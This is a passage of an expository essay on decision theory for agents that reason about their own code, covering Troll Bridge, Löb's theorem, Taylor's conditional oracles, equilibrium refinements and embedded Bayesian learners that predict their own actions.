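Experience alone could lead an agent to make a habit of crossing or of not crossing. Suppose that on 1% of days it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross.

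| The agent's habit | Average payoff when it crosses | Average payoff when it stays |
|---|---|---|
| usually crosses | 9.95 | 5 |
| usually stays | 0 | 5 |

An agent that usually crosses nearly always does so deliberately, so it nearly always gets 10 and has good reason to continue. An agent that usually stays crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes every time. In both cases the results reinforce the agent's habit, so its eventual behavior depends on its initial beliefs.

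According to Demski, an agent that also reasons about its own code ends up not crossing the bridge, whatever it believed at first. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses today, it gets 0", and suppose the agent takes its expected utilities from a logical inductor that has had long enough to learn.

1. Suppose that the market has a proof of C when the agent decides, and that the agent crosses.
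2. The agent must be crossing either because it is exploring or because crossing has the higher expected utility.
3. The market respects proofs, so it values crossing at 0 and staying at 5. Crossing therefore doesn't have the higher expected utility.
4. So the agent is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. Hence, if the market has a proof of C, then C is true.
6. The deductive process that supplies the market with theorems can prove line 5 from the code of the agent and the troll. By Löb's theorem, it proves C.
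7. The market now values crossing at 0, and the agent stays except when it explores.

C is then true, because the agent crosses only when it explores. The agent may have crossed safely thousands of times before it found the proof, and it would have kept crossing safely without the proof.

The market has limited time to find proofs each day, so line 6 needs Critch's version of Löb's theorem for limited reasoners. Demski thinks it applies here under some further assumptions. A commenter noticed that *Troll Bridge* applies Löb's theorem to the proof-based agent while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The argument above avoids this problem by deriving all of C from the supposed proof of C before using the theorem.

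### Why an earlier choice only delays the refusal

Choosing a policy using an early state of the market solved several problems that agents choosing single actions fail, so it might help here too. If the early market hasn't yet found the proof of C, it can rate a policy of crossing at nearly 10, and the agent crosses.

The argument also works if "the market" in every line means the early market. The early market improves over time too, so it eventually finds the proof. If this happens at stage 100, an agent that chooses its policy on day n from the market of day log₂(n) keeps crossing until day 2¹⁰⁰. But until then, the agent also can't use anything else useful that the market learns at stage 100 to choose its policy. If the designer fixes the early stage forever, the agent's choice of policy never improves.

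In counterfactual mugging, a predictor can use a more distant digit of π each day, so that the digit stays too hard for the early market. The proof about the bridge doesn't get harder from day to day, because one general argument covers every sufficiently late day.

### A wealthy trader who wants to cross

Demski called the argument for this agent a proof sketch and had not checked it in detail. In the comments, Paul Christiano doubted that it works and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and trades to get the agent to cross.

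Such a trader could break the argument at line 3. Suppose the trader would spend enough to keep the expected utility of crossing at 9 even if a proof of C appeared. The agent would then cross deliberately and get 10, so a proof of C would no longer make C true. Löb's theorem wouldn't apply, and we would have no reason to expect a proof of C. The trader would never have to bet against a theorem, and its bets on safe crossings would pay.

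Demski answers that this depends on how quickly prices respond to proofs. In some logical inductors, the price of a sentence jumps to 1 as soon as the deductive process proves it. A proof of C would then immediately wipe out a trader that had bet on crossing, however rich it was, so line 3 holds. In others, the price rises quickly towards 1 but doesn't jump. Demski would be surprised if this changed the result much, but admits that the delay might block the proof. A follow-up post, *Passing Troll Bridge*, calls the original argument "rather sketchy" and reports that Christiano's comment showed the bridge might be passable.

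Given Christiano's doubt, the argument holds for markets whose prices must reflect proofs immediately, but not for every logical inductor. This is awkward because Eisenstat used the same requirement to solve the logical inductor's five-and-ten problem. There it removed the influence of a mistaken trader, but at the bridge it removes the influence of a correct one.

Demski discusses this kind of escape in a later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. An agent whose beliefs follow logic only loosely may be able to cross, but Demski finds this solution unprincipled. Other people can make a little money by betting against such beliefs, so there is always a reason to make them follow logic more closely, and once they follow it closely enough, the agent stops crossing.

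A fixed margin of doubt would also block Löb's theorem, because the theorem depends on combining proofs. If PA proves A and "A implies B", it also proves B, but if both are merely 95% probable, B may be only 90% probable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes a more radical approach, proposing new logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradictions Löb's theorem causes in many standard ones. An agent that reasons in PA can't simply do the same, because provability in PA meets all the conditions from which Löb's theorem follows.

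### Is the troll unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* dismisses the problem as unfair, although it opposes exploration steps for other reasons. People learn what causes what by running randomised trials, and the troll punishes that. It argues that if good performance requires an assumption, one shouldn't expect an agent to do well in environments where that assumption is false.

The essay shows that similar trolls could defeat most standard methods for learning which of several options gives the highest reward. Some methods occasionally pick an option at random, and the troll can blow up the bridge when they do. Others deliberately try options they have seldom taken. If an agent using such a method starts with a low estimate for crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge during these trials, the agent learns not to cross. Others add a bonus to each option for the information it would bring,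 and the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. Even a person might learn to avoid a bridge that exploded whenever they crossed it out of curiosity.

The essay identifies only one exception, Thompson sampling. An agent using this method picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks each one is, and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. There is no separate exploration step for a troll to detect. A commenter replied that the method is still random, and the essay's writer agreed that a troll could punish the agent for crossing when crossing wasn't its highest-ranked option.

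Demski agrees that a troll which punishes a simple learner for exploring is merely unfair, and proposes two tests for a more interesting problem. The agent must fail regardless of its initial beliefs, and it must have been able to succeed by choosing differently. The simple learner's problem doesn't meet the first test, because a learner that starts out optimistic keeps crossing. The troll could make the learner fail every time by also punishing anyone who crosses without a record of safe crossings. But then nobody could ever build up such a record, so the problem wouldn't meet the second test.

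The agents that reason about themselves meet both tests, as long as the argument from Löb's theorem holds for them. They refuse to cross however optimistic they were at first, yet they would arrive safely if they crossed. In the proof-based form, PA is consistent, so the bridge never explodes and the troll punishes no one. The objection that the problem is unfair therefore explains why simple learners fail, but it doesn't excuse an agent whose own proof makes it certain of an explosion.

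A troll can be tailored to a particular agent. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* noticed that the proof-based argument fails if the agent crosses by default when it finds no useful proofs. Demski answered that the troll could then blow up the bridge whenever the agent acted by default. The problem then still arises, but each change of this kind makes the troll's idea of a "dumb reason" depend more on the agent's code. Demski's test is whether people who favour the agent's decision theory would agree that the reason is bad. Some of them disagree even in the case of the original troll, because they think it makes sense for the agent to treat PA's consistency as something it can control.

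Neither troll contradicts Benson-Tilsen's theorem that the chicken rule leads to the best action, because neither meets the theorem's conditions. The troll that punishes exploration responds to the agent's reason as well as its action. The other troll checks whether PA is consistent, so PA can't prove that crossing is safe. Demski doesn't expect agents to meet such trolls often, and uses the problem mainly to test theories of what would follow from a different choice.

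### Knowing when to drop the safeguard

In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Demski suggests that an agent might rely on the chicken rule in general but sensibly decide not to use it at the bridge. The difficulty is that what the agent would do if it found a proof of its own action affects what it can work out when it finds no such proof.

Switching the safeguard off would not get the agent across. Suppose the exploring agent never explores at the bridge and has no chicken rule. A proof of C would keep it from crossing, and C would then be true just because it didn't cross, so the spurious proof from the five-and-ten problem returns. *Troll Bridge* calls this a "catch-22" because agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes another harmful proof possible.

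The agent would have to refuse to act on the proof as well. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which describes a similar troll, notes that such a proof doesn't go through if the agent is committed to defying it. Suppose the agent would cross on finding a proof of C, and the troll punishes only random exploration. The agent would then get 10, so a proof of C would make C false. A sound theory therefore can't prove C, and the agent never has to carry out its commitment. But this commitment is another form of chicken rule, and if the troll treats it as one more dumb reason for crossing, a proof of C makes C true again.

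Another suggestion is that the agent should stop thinking about the bridge before it finds the proof. Demski objects that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when many of its other beliefs were still poor. Demski also does not think it would be safe for the agent to find the proof and then forget it. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has ever discovered this arrangement. An agent that discovers it and then forgets it no longer knows which action to take, and may be punished for choosing wrongly.

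In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the agent keep two estimates for each action: the utility it expects if it learns that it takes the action, and the utility it uses when deciding whether to take it. Suppose both are 10 for crossing. If the agent found a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, the first estimate would have to fall, but the second could stay at 10. The agent would then cross and get 10. So the proof would not make its conclusion true, Löb's theorem would not apply, and both estimates could stay at 10.

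Demski argues that if an agent's two estimates differ, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that are certain to lose it money overall. Demski therefore wants the estimates to come to agree in practice, as the agent gains experience, without any rule that forces them to agree in every imagined case.

Demski had not worked out how an agent could learn such estimates. One idea is to base decisions on a new kind of conditional bet. The market refunds the bet if the agent doesn't take the action, and the bet's price doesn't automatically follow a proof about what the action leads to. An agent that used these bets would probably still need the chicken rule, because it learns nothing from a bet that is always refunded. But if it found that it had crossed, it could no longer conclude that the rule was the reason, since the bets might have favoured crossing.

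## An oracle that answers by the limit of vanishing mistakes

A designer can use mistakes to value rejected options without having the agent make any. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the $5 bill but takes the $10 bill by mistake with probability h. Then

E[U | take $10] = (10 × h) / h = 10

The h cancels out, so the value stays at 10 as h shrinks towards zero. The ratio is undefined at zero, but the designer can use the limit, which is also 10. The mistakes exist only in this calculation, so the agent can take the $10 every time, whereas an agent that explores has to take the worse bill now and then.

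Game theorists worked out this method long before anyone applied it to programs that know their own code. Players in a game also need to know what would follow from moves that nobody will make.

### Trembling hands

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. Suppose a newcomer may open a shop next to an established one. If the newcomer stays away, it gets 1. If it opens, the owner of the old shop can start a price war, which leaves both with 0, or share the trade, which gives each 2. In one Nash equilibrium, the owner plans a price war and the newcomer stays away. The owner loses nothing by planning this because the newcomer never opens, but a sensible owner would not carry out the plan if the newcomer did open.

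Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, excludes equilibria of this kind by supposing that players may make mistakes. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games in which players make every possible mistake with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. If the newcomer opens by mistake with probability h, planning a price war lowers the owner's expected payoff by 2h compared with planning to share. The owner therefore does better by planning to share, however small h is, and the newcomer then does better by opening. Selten proves that every finite game has such an equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did.

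In a sequential equilibrium, as Kreps and Wilson define it in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982), each player's strategy is the best one from every point in the game onwards, given what the player would believe there, even if the game will never reach that point. Ordinary conditional probability gives the beliefs at points the game can reach. Kreps and Ramey explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987) how to find the rest. One gives every move a positive probability, calculates the beliefs, and takes their limit as the probabilities approach those in the equilibrium strategies. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, combine their own proof with an earlier one to show that perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for all but exceptional payoffs.

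### Faces, edges and corners

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) replaces the sequence of mistakes with a lexicographic probability system, which is an ordered list of probability distributions. The agent compares options using the first distribution and turns to the next one only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

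Their example is a die that almost always lands on a face but might conceivably land on an edge or even a corner.

| Distribution | Each of 6 faces | Each of 12 edges | Each of 8 corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| third | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

A bet that pays $1 on face 2 or any edge is better than a bet that pays $1 on face 1, because the two faces are equally likely and landing on an edge is possible. But if the bet on face 1 pays even a cent more, it is better, because an edge is infinitely less likely than a face.

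To condition on an event, the agent drops every distribution that gives the event probability zero and conditions the rest in the ordinary way. For example, given that the die did not land on a face, the second distribution moves to the top of the list and each edge has a probability of 1/12.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel's companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), shows that such lists are interchangeable with sequences of vanishing mistakes if there are finitely many possibilities. One can also read a list as a single distribution with infinitesimal parts. Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* describes a list of two distributions as the first plus ε times the second, where ε is infinitesimal. But with infinitely many possibilities, infinitesimals can express more than lists can.

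In the five-and-ten problem, the first distribution might make it certain that the agent takes the $5, and the second that it takes the $10 and gets 10. Conditioning on taking the $10 then gives the right value. But the second distribution could equally make it certain that the agent takes the $10 and gets 0. A ranked list can include the missing value but doesn't determine it, which was also the weakness of Popper functions.

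In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT* (CDT is causal decision theory), Abram Demski similarly argues that reasonable ways of conditioning on zero-probability events will all resemble limits, but that it is far from obvious how to construct the right limits for facts about programs. He credits Jessica Taylor with one way of doing so.

### What a conditional oracle answers

In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor starts from the idea that an agent stuck on the $5 is in a very unstable position. If it gives the $10 any positive probability, its estimates become perfect. Taylor therefore looked for a form of EDT that rules out such positions.

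Another obstacle is that an evidential agent that considers every possible world has to work out what happens in worlds that contain the agent itself. To do that, it has to run its own program, which again considers every possible world, and so on without end. Researchers avoid this loop with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. But if the condition in a question has probability zero, an ordinary reflective oracle may give any answer. Depending on the oracle, the agent could always take the $10 or always take the $5.

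Taylor's conditional oracle answers questions about four programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, each of which returns 0 or 1. The question is whether m₁ is more likely to return 1, given that n₁ does, than m₂ is, given that n₂ does. Multiplying out the two ratios avoids any division:

answer 1 if Pr(m₁ and n₁) × Pr(n₂) > Pr(m₂ and n₂) × Pr(n₁)

answer 0 if Pr(m₁ and n₁) × Pr(n₂) < Pr(m₂ and n₂) × Pr(n₁)

Here Pr(n₂), for example, is the probability that n₂ returns 1. If the two sides are equal, either answer counts as correct. This includes the case where one of the conditions has probability zero, because both sides are then zero.

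For the two bills, an output of 1 means taking the $10, and Taylor rescales utility so that the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.

```
U():
    return A()

A():
    ask the oracle: is U() = 1 more likely
        given A() = 1 than given A() = 0?
    return the oracle's answer
```

An oracle is a complete table of answers. The programs involved are U, A and one that returns the opposite of A. Each question has four places to fill with these programs, so there are 3⁴ = 81 questions, each with two possible answers, and 2⁸¹ possible tables. Taylor considers a probability distribution Q over these tables. One table is drawn from Q, and all the programs use it.

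Q determines the answers, and because the programs act on those answers, it also determines the behaviour that the answers are supposed to be correct about. Requiring the answers to be correct is not enough, though. If Q always answers 0, the agent always takes the $5, so "A() = 1" has probability zero and 0 counts as correct.

Taylor's stricter requirement uses fully mixed distributions, which give every table a positive probability. A distribution Q leads to a distribution Q′ if some sequence of fully mixed distributions approaches Q while distributions of correct answers about the members of that sequence approach Q′, or if Q′ is an average of such limits. Q is reflective if it leads to itself. Its answers about an action that never happens must then be limits of correct answers about agents whose oracles sometimes err.

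### Why such an oracle exists

Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that at least one distribution leads to itself. In the simplest case, we can draw a square with Q on the horizontal axis and what Q leads to on the vertical axis. An unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where Q leads to itself. Kakutani's theorem extends this to many dimensions, and to cases where a point leads to a set of points. It requires each set to contain at least one point and all averages of its points, and the graph to contain all its limit points.

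To show that every Q leads to something, Taylor takes any fully mixed distribution R and forms

Qₙ = (1 − 1/n) × Q + (1/n) × R

Each Qₙ is fully mixed, and the sequence approaches Q as n grows. For each Qₙ, choose a distribution of correct answers. These distributions all lie in a closed and bounded space, so a subsequence converges, and Q maps to its limit. The definition includes averages and limits to meet the other two requirements, though Taylor still has to check that taking averages doesn't leave out any limit points.

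### The agent takes the $10

Let Q be any reflective distribution for the two bills.

1. Q leads to itself, so it is a limit of distributions of correct answers about fully mixed distributions, or an average of such limits.
2. Under a fully mixed distribution, some tables tell the agent to take the $10 and others tell it to take the $5. Both actions therefore have a positive probability.
3. Given that the agent takes the $10, the universe returns 1 with certainty. Given that it takes the $5, the universe never returns 1.
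4. The only correct answer to the agent's question is therefore 1.
5. This is true at every step of every sequence, so it is also true of the limits and their averages.
6. Q therefore gives the answer 1 with certainty, and the agent always takes the $10.

The agent can be certain that it will take the $10 and still value the $5 correctly. It doesn't learn the $5's value by taking it, so an enormous number of options would not mean an enormous wait. But the agent needs an oracle that already encodes what the universe's program does.

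Demski compares the agent to one that learns from an infinite series of agents, each exploring less than the one before. Unlike the agent itself, they all make mistakes. He suspects that a decision problem could exploit this difference, and Taylor leaves open whether a version of Troll Bridge would defeat the agent.

The construction does at least separate two problems that exploration handles the same way. In Demski's Scary Door problem, an agent thinks red doors may hide monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed, and it can find out only by opening one. An agent that explores will eventually open a door. Taylor's agent can leave the doors shut and still reliably take the $10, but it may never learn whether the doors were safe.

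### A threat with probability zero

Taylor's oracle compares only two options at a time. To handle more, Taylor split the agent into a chain of smaller agents, each of which either takes one option or passes control to the next. The fully mixed oracles seemed to keep every agent in the chain sensible, and Taylor proved that they do in a problem with three bills. Taylor later found a counterexample, so *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* now carries a correction.

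A gatekeeper can end the game with a utility of 0 or pass control to a chooser, who can take 1/2 or 1. Both want the highest total, so the gatekeeper should pass and the chooser should take 1. Yet there is a reflective distribution in which the gatekeeper always passes and the chooser always takes 1/2. The chooser's oracle implies that if the chooser took 1, the gatekeeper would have ended the game.

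The following probabilities, which are the author's own, show how this can happen. The chooser's program has an output even when the gatekeeper never passes control to it, so each row describes both programs.

| Gatekeeper | Chooser's output | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | 1/2 | 1 − h − 2h² | 1/2 |
| ends the game | 1 | h | 0 |
| passes | 1 | h² | 1 |
| ends the game | 1/2 | h² | 0 |

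The value of choosing 1 is

E[U | chooser outputs 1] = (0 × h + 1 × h²) / (h + h²) = h / (1 + h)

If h is 0.01, choosing 1 is worth about 0.0099, while choosing 1/2 is worth almost exactly 0.5. The oracle correctly tells the chooser to take 1/2. It also correctly tells the gatekeeper to pass, because passing is worth about 0.5 and ending the game is worth 0. As h shrinks, the probability that the gatekeeper ends the game tends to zero, but so does the value of choosing 1.

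The gatekeeper's threat resembles the price war that Selten's definition ruled out. It is irrational, because carrying it out would hurt the gatekeeper as much as the chooser, yet here the limit of vanishing mistakes supports it. A comment on Demski's essay notes that the oracle ensures that conditional values exist, but not that agents "behave even remotely sanely" in the cases that define those values.

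For a single agent with three options, Taylor suggests an oracle that can give more than two answers, so that the agent doesn't have to split the decision into a chain of two-way choices. An agent that selects whole policies would also need such an oracle, since it chooses once among many options. But Taylor still considers the counterexample a serious problem for decisions made in several stages and for groups of agents that share a goal.

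### When the kind of noise matters

For the two bills, the details of the mistakes do not matter as long as the mistakes vanish, because the $10 pays 10 whatever causes the agent to take it. Calculus deals with 0/0 in a similar way, and a smooth curve has the same slope at a point from whichever side one approaches it.

It fails when different mistakes lead to the same policy with different results. The following example is the author's own. Suppose an agent is certain to adopt policy A, which is worth 5. It could adopt policy B only through one of two mistakes. One has probability h and leads to a utility of 0, while the other has probability h² and leads to a utility of 10. Then

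E[U | B] = (0 × h + 10 × h²) / (h + h²) = 10h / (1 + h)

This tends to 0 as h shrinks. Swapping the two probabilities gives a value of 10 / (1 + h), which tends to 10.

| h | B's value if the bad mistake is likelier | B's value if the good mistake is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 9.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 9.99 |
| limit | 0 | 10 |

Both sequences of mistakes end with the same agent, which is certain to adopt A, but the agent should keep A under one sequence and switch to B under the other. If the two mistakes always have equal probabilities, the limit is 5. Other fixed proportions can give any other value between 0 and 10. If the proportions keep changing, there may be no limit.

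*Two Notions of Best Response* takes this into account by giving a zero-probability action an upper and a lower bound instead of a single value. An action counts as a best response if its value is at least as high as the others' under some choice of infinitesimal mistakes. For policy B, the bounds would be 0 and 10, so both A and B could count as best. This accurately describes what the agent's probabilities imply, but it doesn't determine which policy the agent should adopt.

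A similar difficulty, known in mathematics as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, lies behind Myrvold's two answers about a random point on a circle through the poles. The circle has no area, so one can instead condition on a thin region around it and let that region shrink to the circle. A strip of constant width gives a probability of 1/2 that the point is closer to the equator than to a pole. A wedge between two lines of longitude gives about 0.71, because it is widest at the equator. Kolmogorov concluded that it makes no sense to condition on a zero-probability event without saying how one approaches it as a limit.

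The agent faces the same ambiguity, but it matters more here than in a question about geometry, because the agent's choice of limit can determine which policy it adopts.

### Mistakes made together or separately

When several programs or players are involved, it also matters whether their mistakes coincide. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets 1 if the other defects too and 3 if the other cooperates. Suppose both players are certain to cooperate. Let q be the proportion of one player's mistaken defections in which the other player defects too. Then

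E[U | defect] = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

Cooperating is worth 2, so each player should keep cooperating if q is at least 1/2. If the mistakes are independent, q tends to zero as they become rarer, so defecting is worth 3 in the limit and cooperation breaks down.

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) uses limits of this kind to argue that cooperation can be rational even in a game played only once. In a dependency equilibrium, each player maximises conditional expected utility. The expected utility of a move that nobody makes is a limit along a sequence of distributions that give every combination of moves a positive probability. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium because some such sequence supports it. Spohn, who denied that people have probabilities for their own options, interprets these probabilities as other people's beliefs about each player.

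Spohn's treatment of a coordination game shows how much depends on the sequence. Ann and Bob want to go to a concert together. If both choose Bach, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Spohn says that both choosing Bach is a dependency equilibrium only if one approximates the zeros "in an appropriate way". If more than half of Bob's mistaken trips to Stravinsky coincided with Ann's, his expected payoff from Stravinsky would be more than the 1 he gets from Bach, and he would no longer choose Bach.

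Allowing any sequence of mistakes makes the standard easy to meet. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, on a 2015 workshop that Taylor took part in, proposed a similar equilibrium for evidential agents. A commenter pointed out that the definition is very easy to satisfy if one can choose the mistakes, and the reply conceded that it was probably wrong.

Selten's players tremble independently, which would also remove the gatekeeper's threat. If the gatekeeper ends the game by mistake with probability k whatever the chooser does, choosing 1 is worth 1 − k and choosing 1/2 is worth half as much, so the chooser takes 1. But independent mistakes give the wrong result when a predictor runs a copy of the agent. Slepnev calculated that in Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes both boxes will continue to do so if the two copies err separately.

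In Taylor's construction, both copies ask the same question and look up the answer in the same table, so if one makes a mistake, the other makes the same one. The agent therefore takes only the closed box. But because the table is shared, the answers to the gatekeeper's and chooser's different questions can also be wrong together.

The author suggests a possible compromise in which errors in the answers to different questions are independent, but everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer. This would remove the gatekeeper's threat and preserve the result in Newcomb's problem. But if a predictor made its prediction by asking a different question, its errors would be independent of the agent's, and the agent might again take both boxes.

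### Should costly mistakes be rarer?

Game theorists have also tried to restrict which mistakes can be more likely than others. In one game that Blume and colleagues discuss, a player is certain the opponent will play C and must choose between M and B.

| | Opponent plays L | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses M | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Player chooses B | 0 | 2 | 3 |

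M and B are equally good against C, so the player's choice depends on the opponent's possible mistakes. The player should choose M if L is infinitely more likely than R, and B if R is infinitely more likely than L.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, a stricter version of Selten's, settles such cases by requiring that a worse mistake be infinitely less likely than a milder one. In this game, each player can also make a third move, which does worse than B when the other player plays as expected. Myerson's rule therefore makes B the more likely mistake. The opponent then prefers R to C, so the equilibrium in which the players choose M and C is not proper. The only proper equilibrium is B and R, which gives each player a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

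The rule is plausible for people, who take more care when more is at stake. It is harder to justify for a program's hardware faults, since a cosmic ray is no less likely to flip a bit when the consequences are worse. The rule also requires the agent to know how bad each mistake would be before it can estimate how likely the mistake is. For policy B in the author's example, the agent would have to start with the values that the limit was supposed to provide.

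## Learning agents that predict their own actions

We can give rejected options a value by assuming the agent sometimes chooses them by mistake and letting the probability of mistakes shrink to zero, but someone has to choose how likely each mistake is. An agent might instead learn from experience what it tends to do and what tends to follow. This requires it to treat its own actions as part of the world it is trying to predict.

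### One model for actions and observations

Such an agent records its life as a single sequence: an action, an observation, another action, and so on. Rewards count as part of the observations. One probability model covers the whole sequence, so for any history h it supplies two forecasts:

Pr(action | h)

Pr(observation | h, action) = Pr(h, action, observation) / Pr(h, action)

The agent forecasts its own behaviour by assigning a probability to each action it could take. An evidential agent chooses between actions by comparing the expected utility conditional on each one, which is undefined for any action to which the agent gives probability zero.

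*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) finds two natural ways to apply EDT to such sequences. In action-evidential decision theory, the agent predicts the next observation from the history and its next action. In policy-evidential decision theory, it also conditions on following its policy at every later step.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite, and it may later meet a kitten. Infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so both kinds of evidential agent plan not to pet any. The policy-evidential agent takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't pay the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count its restraint as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. Everitt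 and colleagues think both agents do worse than they could, because petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the parasite.

Both theories assume that the agent's model gives every action a positive probability in every hidden state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, this means the predictor must have some chance of error. The assumption is stricter than the evidential calculation requires. If a perfect predictor fills the box half the time, taking one box still has an overall probability of 1/2, so its conditional expected utility is defined.

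Policy-evidential theory also requires the agent's life to be finite. If the model gives each of two actions a probability of 1/2 at every step, the agent follows a given policy for ten steps with probability 1/1,024, and for 1,000 steps with probability about 10⁻³⁰¹. Over an infinite life, the probability is zero. Following a policy depends only on what the agent does in the situations that arise, so it can be far more probable than adopting one complete policy out of 2¹⁰²⁴.

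In policy-evidential theory, the agent conditions on what it has already seen, and its policy must still look best at each later step. The theory is therefore not updateless, despite its name. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that has seen heads refuses to pay. Requiring the policy to look best at later steps also blocks a kind of wishful thinking. An agent might plan to do something very improbable whenever it rains, which would make rain seem less likely. Once it rained, though, the agent would usually have no reason to follow through, so the theory doesn't recommend the plan.

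Everitt and colleagues assume the agent already has an accurate model. They also acknowledge that it follows a deterministic policy even though its model always leaves some doubt about what the agent will do. An agent that learned from its own behaviour would gradually lose that doubt.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns the joint model. Each of its hypotheses, called a "universe", assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent starts with a weight for each universe. After every action and every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that universe gave to the event, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The agent therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, whereas a conventional Bayesian learner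 such as AIXI updates only on observations.

The agent averages the universes' forecasts of its observations, using its current weights, and ignores their forecasts of its own actions. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the averaged forecast, which Meulemans and colleagues call the embedded best response. This way of choosing is action-evidential theory with a learned model.

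The calculation fails on any history in which a candidate policy takes an action to which the average of the universes gives zero probability. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to guarantee this.

The condition ensures that a rejected action has a defined value, but that value may come entirely from universes the agent considers very unlikely. The following version of the five-and-ten problem is the author's own. The agent cares only about today's money, and in all three universes the $5 bill pays $5.

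| Universe | Initial weight | What the agent does | What the $10 bill pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | always takes the $5 | – |
| B | 0.015 | tosses a coin | $0 |
| C | 0.005 | tosses a coin | $10 |

Only B and C allow the agent to take the $10, so

E[U | take $10] = (0.0075 × 0 + 0.0025 × 10) / 0.01 = 2.5

The agent takes the $5. Universe A predicted this with certainty, while B and C each gave it a probability of 1/2, so B and C lose half their weight relative to A. But B remains three times as probable as C, and the $10 is still worth $2.50 the next day. After ten days, the agent gives itself only about one chance in 100,000 of taking the $10, and its estimate of the bill's value hasn't changed. (A purely random universe with a much smaller weight would give all other histories a positive probability and would hardly affect these numbers.)

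This agent also satisfies the main condition of Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorem, which they call a grain of truth. The condition is that the true universe, consisting of the agent and its surroundings, has a positive weight. Universe A meets it because it correctly predicts everything that happens to an agent that always takes the $5. Under the theorem, the agent's forecasts then converge to the truth with probability 1 along the history that actually occurs. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent would have received if it had taken the $10.

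Meulemans and colleagues discuss this limitation for conventional Bayesian learners, which can keep falsely believing that any change of policy would be disastrous. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer identified a partial exception. Suppose such learners play the same game repeatedly, see all of each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Once their beliefs agree with everything that happens, some Nash equilibrium produces exactly the same play, even if they are wrong about moves that nobody makes. This result fails in more general settings where players have to learn their payoffs, as the agent in the example has to learn its payoff from the $10.

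### Learning about cooperation by defecting

An agent can sometimes learn about an action it has never taken, if its hypotheses connect that action with actions it has taken. Meulemans and colleagues show this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this some prior probability. Each gives the remaining probability to the hypothesis that the other player's policy was drawn independently.

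With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating with a copy earns 1 more than defecting, because the copy makes the same choice. Cooperating with an independent player earns 1 less than defecting, whatever that player does. An agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Suppose that the prior probability of a copy is 10%, so both agents begin by defecting. Each round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are copies, because an independent player would match them only if its policy also happened to defect. Let m be the prior probability that an independent player would defect forever against a defector. The probability of a copy then rises towards

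0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9m)

If m is 5%, this limit is about 69%. Once the probability passes 50%, both agents switch permanently to cooperating, although neither has ever seen the result of cooperating. If m is 20%, the limit is about 36%, and they defect forever. (The percentages are the author's own.) The outcome depends on the agents' priors, and Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high prior probability of a copy, because a universe with two identical agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents.

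Once the agents are certain to cooperate, the value of defecting becomes 0/0, so Meulemans and colleagues use limits. In one version of their theory, each agent may have its own sequence of doubts that shrink to zero. In another, all agents share a distribution q over the universes that nature or a designer allows. The researchers mix a small amount of q into the true universe and let that amount shrink to zero, so q alone determines the forecast for every action not taken. The agents then agree about what would follow from a different choice, but they haven't learned this from experience.

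### An agent outside its own hypotheses

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the true universe includes the agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program can approximate from below, but no program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in this way. If AIXI's hypotheses also covered its own actions, none of them would describe those actions correctly.

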